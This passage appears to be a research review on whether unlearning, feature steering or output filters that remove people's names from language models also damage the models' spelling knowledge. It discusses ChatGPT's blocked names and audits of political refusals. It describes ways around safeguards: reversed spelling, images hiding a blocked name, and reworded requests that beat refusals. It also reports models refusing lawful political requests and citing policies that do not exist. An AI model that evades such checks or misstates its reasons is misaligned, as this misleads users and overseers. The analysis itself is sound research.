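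Researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, while steering against it had no interpretable effect.

In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Communist Party, and steering it had much the same effects as in Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering in the opposite direction stopped the refusals, but the text became much less coherent, and the model mostly made up text instead of reciting the copyrighted works.

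The researchers did check for some side effects. For the two political latents in the first comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers to 30 prompts and found that they stayed coherent as their political slant changed. Steering had almost no effect on the model that lacked the latent. When the researchers steered each model on prompts about other countries, the models began to write about the Communist Party or American superiority unprompted. They treat this as evidence that each latent is tied to one country, but it is a side effect for a user who asked about another country. These checks did not test general ability or spelling.

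The risk to spelling is probably low for latents like these, because they fire on words with many different first letters. Other latents are narrower and closer to specific names. Jiralerspong and Bricken found separate latents in Qwen for the sovereignty of Taiwan and the status of Hong Kong, and one related to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A latent that fires mainly on "Falun" would be more likely to also encode that the word starts with F.

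These narrower latents are also less reliable. The Falun Gong latent did not steer the model consistently, and the specific pro-China latents appeared in only two or three of five training runs with different settings or random starting points. Someone who wants to change how Qwen talks about a sensitive subject could use the broad latent, which appeared in every run. Removing a particular name would require a latent specific to that name, which carries a greater risk of damaging the model's knowledge of how the name is spelled.

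## Experiments that unlearn named people

A developer who must remove knowledge of a person from a model before releasing it for download has to change the weights. Researchers usually do this by training the model further on questions about the person. One of the experiments on this kind of training includes a question about the letters in a word, and the others provide only indirect evidence about spelling.

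### Training a model to forget a person

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make correct answers more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse for the forget set. Used alone it soon ruins the model, so developers add a term that keeps training on the retain set. With $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer and $\theta$ for the weights, the training minimises

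$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The forget term falls as answers about the person become less probable. The retain term falls as the other answers become more probable, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The forget term can fall without limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this by multiplying the push by

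$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The factor is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less probable than it was in the original model. Other methods train a replacement answer. "I don't know" fine-tuning teaches the model to give that reply, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer such a reply to the correct answer.

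Unlearning does much less damage to other knowledge when training includes a retain term. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) unlearned one popular entity at a time from Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all reduced the score for retained knowledge from 51.2 to 0 without retain data, but only to between 44.9 and 46.6 with it.

The forget set determines how directly the training acts on a name. If the answer to "When was J. K. Rowling born?" is only a date, the loss does not penalise the model for writing "Rowling". In TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 invented authors, the answers are full sentences that often repeat the author's name. Gradient ascent on those answers trains the model not to write the name, even when the question contains it.

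### Choosing the neighbours

A retain set covers everything else the model knows, which is too much to test, so researchers test neighbour sets, usually chosen by profession or by links between people. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) gives two examples of neighbours for Rowling: Mark Twain, who was also a writer, and Emma Watson, who starred in the films of Rowling's books. Choi and colleagues treated two Wikipedia pages as linked if each referred to the other. For each of 20 entities, they took the ten most viewed linked pages about people, which gave 144 different neighbours.

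Both choices are based on meaning. A neighbour set based on spelling would contain words like "Rowland" and "bowling", and nobody seems to have built one for a person.

### Questions with the same wording

Chang and Lee suspected that tests based on profession and links miss the knowledge most at risk, so they tested questions that share wording with the forgotten ones. They unlearned ten public figures, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also unlearned a small share of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark from a version of Llama-2-7B trained on that benchmark.

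To compare wording, they first had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the fewest single-character changes that turn one masked question into the other and computed

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer question}}.$$

"When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" are identical once the names are masked, so their similarity is 1. Chang and Lee counted questions as similar if their similarity was 0.75 or higher. The questions about linked people and people in the same profession all had a similarity of 0.4 or less to the forgotten questions.

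The four methods were adjusted to reach similar levels of forgetting, without a retain term. The answers were scored on four measures, including overlap with the correct answer and the probability of that answer. The table shows how much of the original score was lost on each group of questions about real people.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
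| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Similarly worded questions lost the most with every method, by 3 to 12 percentage points. All the edits were imprecise, since even the least affected group lost 42% of its score.

Chang and Lee write that the same pattern appeared with the invented authors, but the scores in their appendix contradict this. With three of the methods, scores fell less on similarly worded questions than on questions about other authors (35% against 42% for gradient ascent, for example). With NPO, they fell by the same amount on both. The evidence for the wording result therefore comes only from the ten real people.

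After gradient ascent, the model's score fell by 79 to 84% on similarly worded questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products, compared with 51% on questions about people. This is evidence against the idea that the damage falls mainly on entities similar to the target. But the model scored lower from the start on the questions that weren't about people, so its knowledge of those subjects may have been weaker and easier to disrupt.

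Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question to check whether the exact wording mattered. The similarly worded group still lost 2 to 9 points more than the differently worded group, depending on the method. But most of this difference comes from the starting scores. Before unlearning, the similarly worded group scored 0.702 and the differently worded group 0.617. After gradient ascent, they scored almost the same, at 0.310 and 0.313.

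A paraphrase of "When was Nelson Mandela born?" still asks for a date of birth. If unlearning weakens a model's ability to give dates of birth, the model will answer both versions less accurately. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of asking for the same kind of fact.

This result is only an analogy for spelling. It concerns the wording of whole questions rather than the spelling of single words, and names are masked before the questions are compared, so their spelling cannot affect the similarity score. Still, the result shows that collateral damage can follow something other than a person's profession or connections, which is a reason to test spelling too.

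### A letter question about "Challenger"

One published example comes much closer to spelling. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L.

Five of the six unlearned models failed. The NPO model answered C, which occurs only once in the word. Another denied that the word has a double L, and a third answered E, which appears twice but repeats later than L. The model trained with gradient ascent and a retain term gave a confused answer, and the one trained with RMU, which scrambles activations on the forget set, repeated the word "Answer". Only the model trained with JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, still answered L.

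This appears to be the only published question about the letters in a word tied to unlearned content. It was chosen to illustrate a problem, and the word names a spacecraft rather than a person. Peleg and colleagues do not report asking the same question about an unrelated word such as "Commander", so the failure could reflect a general loss of spelling or of the ability to follow the question. The RMU model's output looks more like a broken answer than an error in spelling knowledge.

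Their broader scores suggest that some of the damage was specific to words from the forgotten topic. They tested questions that use such a word in another sense, such as how deep the ocean is at Challenger Deep. They also tested general knowledge, and unrelated questions in the same form as the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

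| Model | General knowledge | Same form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 64 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 |

NPO and RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by only one or two points, but lowered its score on questions with a shared word by 12 and 14 points. Peleg and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data, in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. Such data contains no examples that would teach the model to distinguish the word from the disaster. The same is likely to happen with a politician's surname if it appears in every forgotten question and in no retained one.

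Challenger Deep is also the closest thing to a test with a shared name. None of the person-unlearning experiments seems to include people chosen because they share a first name or surname with the target. Choi and colleagues may have relatives with the same surname among the linked people in their data, but they do not report separate results for those relatives.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error caused by suppressing answers too strongly. Suppose an ideal model, trained only on retained data, would give some set of answers with probability $\rho$, and unlearning holds that probability to at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\rho$, the unlearned model differs from the ideal model by at least $\rho-\alpha$, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any set of answers. For example, if the ideal model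 would name Kate Bush as the singer of "Wuthering Heights" with probability 0.9, and removing George Bush holds the combined probability of all answers containing "Bush" to at most 0.1, the error is at least 0.8.

### Whether the written name survives

Unlearning one person can badly damage a model's ability to name others. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, unlearned 30 real people one at a time. They then tested whether the model could fill in a name missing from a description, using only cases it had got right before unlearning. After enough gradient ascent to remove the target completely, Mistral-7B could supply only 9.3% of other people's names and Llama 3.1 8B 11.6%.

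One unlearning method limits the damage by asking the model to list facts about the person, then training it against both those facts and descriptive sentences. With this method, Mistral-7B still supplied 69.8% of the other names.

The two halves of the method had very different effects on Mistral-7B. After training only against the facts, with the person's name given as context, the model could still name the target in 80.1% of cases and other people in 83.5%. After training only against whole sentences, which include the name, the figures were 0% and 17.0%. This suggests that penalising the name itself accounts for much of the damage to other names, although the sentences were also longer and needed more training.

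A model that no longer produces a name from a description may still know how to write it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors. Once it had stopped giving their full names when asked, they trained it briefly on the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a small amount of this training brought forgotten names back. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, and the new training questions were about other people, so the model must still have known how to write the forgotten names.

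The name can also return without any retraining. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) described people without naming them and asked for another fact about them. After three kinds of unlearning, Qwen3-8B wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning in 90 to 94% of cases. Llama-3-8B did so in only 0 to 36% of cases, but unlearning had damaged that model so badly that its accuracy on a check of retained knowledge fell from 100% to 52% or less.

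Both findings concern names written as whole tokens, and a model can produce the token "Snowden" without being able to identify its first letter. The findings still make it less likely that ordinary unlearning erases the string. They also suggest another explanation for the Challenger failure, which is that the model may retain the word's spelling but stop answering properly when a question contains the unlearned word.

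A model that has unlearned hazardous biology can fail harmless questions when the prompt also mentions a related topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an RMU model that scored 56.4% on MMLU. When they added a question about hazardous knowledge before each MMLU question, its score fell to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may have come from the distraction of an extra question, since the comparison is with the same model's score on MMLU alone. The model could also say which pigment makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the question followed an introduction containing terms such as "biosecurity". A spelling question about an unlearned person could fail in the same way, because it is harmless but has to contain the name.

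### What spreads the damage

Unlearning one fact can change the weights in much the same way as unlearning another. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The updates had a cosine similarity of 0.84, which the paper describes as unlearning the Madrid fact 84% as strongly as the Paris fact.

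The figure compares directions of change in the weights, not the model's answers. A small update that weakens the Paris fact also weakens the Madrid fact, about 84% as much as an equally large update aimed at Madrid itself. The model could still answer "Madrid" afterwards if it had learned the fact well enough.

The overlap comes from how training computes an update. For one token and one weight matrix, the update is the product of the incoming activation $a$ and the gradient $g$, the signal for how the output should change. The similarity of two such updates is therefore

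$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\cos(a_1,a_2)\,\cos(g_1,g_2).$$

Both sentences have the form "The capital of … is", so their activations just before the answer are very similar. A question about the first letter of "Snowden" and one about Snowden's career differ in form, so their updates should be less alike at that position. At the name's own token, the activations could be almost the same for both questions, in which case only different gradients could protect the spelling knowledge. Comparing the updates would take little compute, but there seem to be no published figures for a fact about a person and a letter of that person's name.

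In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's activations, and found that unlearning damaged the closest examples most. Yoon and colleagues found that questions in the same form as the forgotten ones lie closer to them than questions about the same people in another form, which fits the wording result. These distances are between whole questions, so they do not show whether two names that share letters are close enough to affect each other.

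Such a correlation doesn't show whether shared structure causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six small models, all on English Wikipedia, with different degrees of entanglement between biology and everything else. Each model had 254 million parameters and 16 layers.

In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Their special training did three things:

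- On biology articles, it updated only the reserved parts.
- On a random 10% of other articles, it switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- On the remaining articles, it updated everything as usual.

They used this training for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of steps. Models that received more of it separated biology from other subjects more clearly on all three measures. They then unlearned biology from every model with three standard methods and compared the harm to retained text when prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4.

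A weighted form of gradient ascent and RMU each did about 4 times as much harm to the most entangled model as to the most separated ones. A third method, which moves the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, did about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Since the data and unlearning methods stayed the same, this is good evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral damage.

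The special training may also have changed other properties of the models, so this is not a pure test. The six models fell into two clusters, with the largest change between 40 and 60% special training, which makes the evidence for a gradual effect weaker than six levels might suggest. With RMU, the model with only 20% special training did about as well as the most separated models.

Extending the result from biology to a name is an even larger step. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, while a politician's name is a single item that always occurs with the same letters. Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement by averaging final-layer activations over blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, which would hide a link between one token and its first letter. Their result supports the general idea that removing a name harms spelling more if the two share structure in the model, but it does not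 show how much they share.

Names may also be easier to disrupt than ordinary words, but the evidence compares only three concepts in an image generator. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), "Snoopy" and "Eiffel Tower" disappeared early in training, while "banana" lasted until the end of the fifth pass through the data. The paper suggests that common nouns are more firmly learned because they appear more often in training data.

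If the same is true of spelling in language models, a developer could remove a name without much harm to ordinary words, but other names would be at greater risk. A test after removing "Snowden" should then include names such as "Simpson" and "Sweden" as well as ordinary words such as "sugar".

### Better retain examples

The simplest remedy is to add the knowledge at risk to the retain set. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, models kept much less knowledge when the retain data contained only general instructions than when it also included questions about linked people.

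Chang and Lee compared different neighbour sets as retain data. Training on similarly worded questions preserved, on average, 14.7 percentage points more performance on other such questions than training on the alternatives did. When they instead kept the model's predictions on retain data close to its original predictions, the advantage was 7.35 points. Similarly worded questions usually protected knowledge about linked people and people in the same profession roughly as well as questions chosen for that purpose.

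Results varied widely around the averages. With gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set, the score for similarly worded questions was 0.535 when the retain set contained such questions, 0.287 when it contained questions about linked people, and 0.239 when it contained questions about people in the same profession. With NPO, the corresponding scores were 0.374, 0.371 and 0.409, so including similarly worded questions gave no benefit.

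Peleg and colleagues built a retain set that covers several kinds of neighbour, including unrelated uses of words from the forgotten topic. For gradient ascent with a retain term, switching to their training data raised average accuracy on retained questions from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%, and also improved forgetting. With NPO, the model forgot far more after the switch, but its accuracy on retained questions fell from 40.8% to 39.8%.

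The obvious extension for a sensitive name is to add questions about its letters, its length and other people who share it. A developer would have to write these deliberately, because questions chosen by profession or links would not include them.

Xu and colleagues change how often the model sees each retained example. They rank the examples by distance from the forget set and give each one the weight

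$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{rank}}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of examples that count as near and $\beta$ sets the extra weight. Adding this step to their method raised the score for retained knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, at almost no cost in forgetting. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the loss remained. The remedy would protect spelling only if the retain set already contained spelling questions and these lay near the forget set.

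### More precise updates

Another way to limit damage is to penalise fewer tokens. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates tokens specific to the knowledge being forgotten from those that only carry sentence structure, and counts names among the specific ones. Penalising a name makes sense when the name is the secret, but if the question already contains it, penalising it in the answer could teach the model not to copy it. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) found that methods targeting all nouns or named entities penalise names repeated from the question, such as "Aysha Al-Hashim". Someone who wants to preserve a name's spelling would do better to target the facts, as Yamashita and colleagues did in half of their method.

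Sondej and Yang find the directions that are common across many texts, remove them from the activations and gradients, and compute the weight update from what is left. In a simpler version, they used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to locate the parts of the update that capital-city facts share. Removing whole rows and columns of the update reduced the effect on the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

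On hazardous biology and cybersecurity, their full method forgot more durably than the best earlier one while disrupting general text prediction 30 times less. The factor of 30 matches the disruption limits at which they stopped training, 0.1% for their method and 3% for the others. Comparing the methods at the same limit is more informative. When they held the earlier methods to 0.1%, none lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point.

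This method might protect a general "starts with S" direction, because that direction is common in ordinary text. But the method could fail when the forget set is about one person. Sondej and Yang got the best results by finding common directions in the forget set itself, and if every text in it is about Snowden, the directions for his name are common too. By removing them, the method would protect the knowledge that the developer wants to erase.

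RMU pushes the activations of text to be forgotten towards random targets. Ling and colleagues instead move them towards nearby activations from retained text, which the later layers can still process. When a hazardous question was placed before the MMLU question, their model scored 43.0%, compared with 29.4% for RMU. Their method could help with questions that contain an unlearned name, but replacing the name's activation with that of a neighbouring name might also replace the information about its spelling.

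Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that the training is not tied to one form of question. This sped up forgetting, made forgotten names less likely to return and reduced the loss of other knowledge. Cong and colleagues do not change the original weights. At each generation step, they subtract the predictions of a small assistant model trained on the forget set and its neighbours, then add back those of another trained only on the neighbours. The second assistant could in principle restore spelling, but the original weights still contain the name, which matters if a developer releases them.

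### Separating knowledge during pretraining

The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests keeping sensitive knowledge separate while the model first learns it. This made later unlearning less harmful for biology, but it might not protect the spelling of a name. If texts about Snowden updated only a reserved part of the model, that part might also learn how to spell his name, and removing it would remove the spelling along with the facts. The developer would also have to choose the names before training, but most removal requests arrive afterward.

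## Deployed systems: blocked names and political refusals

The best-documented case of a company blocking personal names in a public product is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In late November 2024, users noticed that it would not write "David Mayer". It stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found five more names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

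### The six names

The table combines reporting on each person from Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*.

| Name | Who | Documented complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim of bribery |
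| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection lawyer | Wrote in 2023 about using the right to be forgotten to delete ChatGPT's data on him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he said he had not asked for a block |
| David Faber | US news anchor | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear, as many people have the name | None known |

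Hood's case has the clearest link between a complaint and a block. ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery scandal, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first came across the block on his name a few months later.

The rest of the list is harder to explain. Turley told 404 Media (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*) that he had not filed a lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters, a radio host, did sue OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT could write his name. Ars Technica concluded that complaints about invented facts were probably behind the other blocks too. Techdirt suspected much the same but said this was speculation.

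OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block by December 3, 2024. The other five names still caused errors that week, and nobody seems to have published a systematic check since. A newer restriction also depends on who is named. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, July 2026) reported that ChatGPT was declining to imitate well-known writers, living and dead.

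### A filter outside the model

The block almost certainly came from a separate program that checked ChatGPT's replies. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests to its models. Willison notes in a 2024 post on *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the problem affected only the consumer apps. If OpenAI had removed the names from a model's weights, developers using the same model would have seen the effect too.

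The way ChatGPT failed also suggests a filter. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) describes how the chatbot would begin an answer, then erase it and show the error. It could write "David de Rothschild", the shorter name of a film producer whom many users suspected of being behind the block. Felton, in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"* (2024), found that it would also repeat "David Meyer".

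The variant spelling is weak evidence on its own, because a model's internal response to a name can also depend on exact spelling, as it did with "Michael Joordan" in Ferrando and colleagues' work. The unaffected API is much stronger evidence.

404 Media reports that ChatGPT also failed when a user tried to get around the block by asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The request did not contain the blocked name, so the filter was probably reacting to the reply. If so, the model had reversed the letters correctly, or at least recognised the name, and written "David Mayer" before the filter stopped it. This suggests that the model could still spell the name, though the evidence is a single informal test.

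### Who else a blocked name affects

A filter that matches the string "David Mayer" applies to everyone with that name. One possible target was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen militant had used his name as an alias, and the confusion had disrupted the professor's travel, bank transactions and correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to him.

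Whoever the intended target was, the block affected everyone with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer, a task that requires only the letters of the name. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge the new name. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to distinguish people who share a name.

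The block also gave outsiders a way to interrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user would have had no obvious way of knowing why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by including a blocked name in the text.

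A filter and an edit to a model's features would affect different people. The filter blocked a full name for everyone who had it, but did not block "David Meyer" or other Davids. Editing a latent that responds to "Mayer" could affect anyone with that surname, and possibly unrelated words. The filter is cruder for namesakes, but it cannot damage the model's knowledge of spelling because it does not change the model.

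### Defamation claims

OpenAI won Walters's lawsuit in May 2025. A Georgia court ruled without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence, that a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have believed ChatGPT's false statement about him. It also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), notes that the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. He argues that lawsuits of this kind have no future if such warnings are always enough. Tedone (2026) considers the effect of the warnings one of several questions the judgment left open.

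A later case has gone better for the person named. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal (2026). In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

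At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true and considers only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling does not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck. Google had relied on the Walters judgment, but Adams held that it did not settle the matter, because the Georgia court had evidence about the warnings and who saw them. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the statements appeared. As a public figure, he must eventually prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and an ignored warning could help him do so.

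This gives companies a reason to act quickly once someone complains, though not necessarily by changing the model. Defamation law concerns statements that reach other people, so a filter that reliably blocks a false statement would prevent further harm of that kind, even if the model could still generate it.

### Correction and erasure

European data protection law may reach further, because it covers the data a company holds as well as what it publishes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, as well as the right to be forgotten. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that it could not correct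 the date but could filter or block answers to certain requests, such as those containing his name.

Blocking Schrems's name would stop the error without correcting it, because the chatbot has to be able to write about him to give his real date of birth. The right to correction therefore conflicts with suppressing a name, whether through a filter or through an edit that damages the model's ability to write it.

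The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT later stopped giving this answer. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb believes this is because the chatbot now searches the web for his name, but suspects that the data behind the false story remains.

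In its complaint, noyb asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer gives inaccurate results. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and the case was still pending 20 months after noyb filed it. This is the only case described here that includes a demand to change the model itself, and no regulator or court in any of the cases has ordered such a change.

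If the regulator did order fine-tuning, the effect on spelling would depend on the training method. Holmen wants the model to stop accusing him of murder, not to lose the ability to spell his name. Training it to give accurate answers about him would keep his name in use, whereas penalising every sentence that links him to the crime would also penalise the tokens of his name. In Yamashita and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, penalising whole sentences harmed the recall of other people's names far more than targeting only the facts did.

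### Whether political refusals follow names

No comparable list of blocked politicians has come to light, but researchers have measured how often models refuse political requests. In the most controlled test, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 72 political requests, all for lawful and nonviolent activities, in three versions each. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns, and they differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

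| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing a few place names raised the refusal rate of the Chinese models by about 62 percentage points. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi explained in detail how to organise a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

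The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising other people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed a view or involved research. The difference was large even when the aim was to support the government. Opposing the government had a smaller effect, raising refusals by 15 percentage points.

These results suggest that the models respond more to the subject of a request than to a forbidden string. The China versions used many different cities, so no single name could account for the pattern. A second task, in which the models only had to classify requests by how much organising they involved, also supports this interpretation. Doubao, a Chinese model, refused to classify 84.7% of the requests for political organising in China but none of 24 comparable non-political items, such as a charity book drive. However, changing "Lyon" to "Guangzhou" also changes which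 country's politics the request concerns, so the experiment cannot fully separate the name from the subject. It also did not vary the names of politicians.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did include named leaders. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, with five that do not, including Japan and the United States. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and satirical poems about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

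Models sometimes refused requests about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, by citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but the same models wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board found no sign that such policies existed and warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

For each place, the Board asked about a leader by name, an office such as "the President", an institution and the government as a whole. It did not compare refusal rates between these versions of the question. That comparison would show whether "Xi Jinping" prompts more refusals than "the President of China", and the Board has already collected the answers needed.

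### What refusals reveal about the model

Neither audit identifies what causes the refusals. The Board switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters and still found a difference, which suggests that the models cause it, but it could not tell whether the reason was training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. Training data alone can change political answers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots.

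Liu and colleagues counted errors from a provider's content filter as refusals, so their figures reflect both the models and the software around them. The two open-weight models also refused more often when a request concerned China, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the weights.

Whatever the cause, the models could often still do the tasks they refused. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues automatically reworded requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and 74.5% of the reworded requests succeeded. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. When they repeated their main experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

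None of this suggests that political refusals damage spelling. A model that declines to criticise the King of Thailand can still write his title, as Gemini 3 Pro did in its refusal to the Board. But neither audit included questions about letters, and refusals could hide such damage. If a developer removed a leader's name from a model and trained it to refuse questions about that leader, users might never see the misspellings that would reveal the damage.

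## Whether current tests would notice lost spelling

After removing knowledge from a model, researchers usually check for side effects with general-knowledge questions, a measure of fluency and questions about related facts. These checks rarely depend on which letters a word contains, so a model could pass all of them and still have lost some of its spelling knowledge.

### What the usual checks leave out

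MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can pick the right statement about mitochondria without knowing that the word starts with M. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) points out that MMLU and similar benchmarks involve individual characters only incidentally. Questions about neighbours don't test spelling either, since a model can recall where Donald Trump was born without knowing how to spell "Trump".

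Fluent output is also weak evidence of spelling knowledge, because a model can write the token "sugar" without being able to name its first letter. Average prediction error on ordinary text includes passages that spell out a word, but these are too rare to affect it much. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 depends on spelling knowledge and that an edit raises the error on those tokens by 5. The average error then rises by 0.00005. If the average was 2 before the edit, that is an increase of 0.0025%, a fortieth of the strict 0.1% limit that Sondej and Yang set for their unlearning method.

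A model's spelling ability can change while its score on a general test stays almost flat. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, retrained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to read single bytes, each holding one English letter, instead of tokens. They weren't trying to remove anything. The model's average on English spelling tasks rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, went from 79.4% to 78.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

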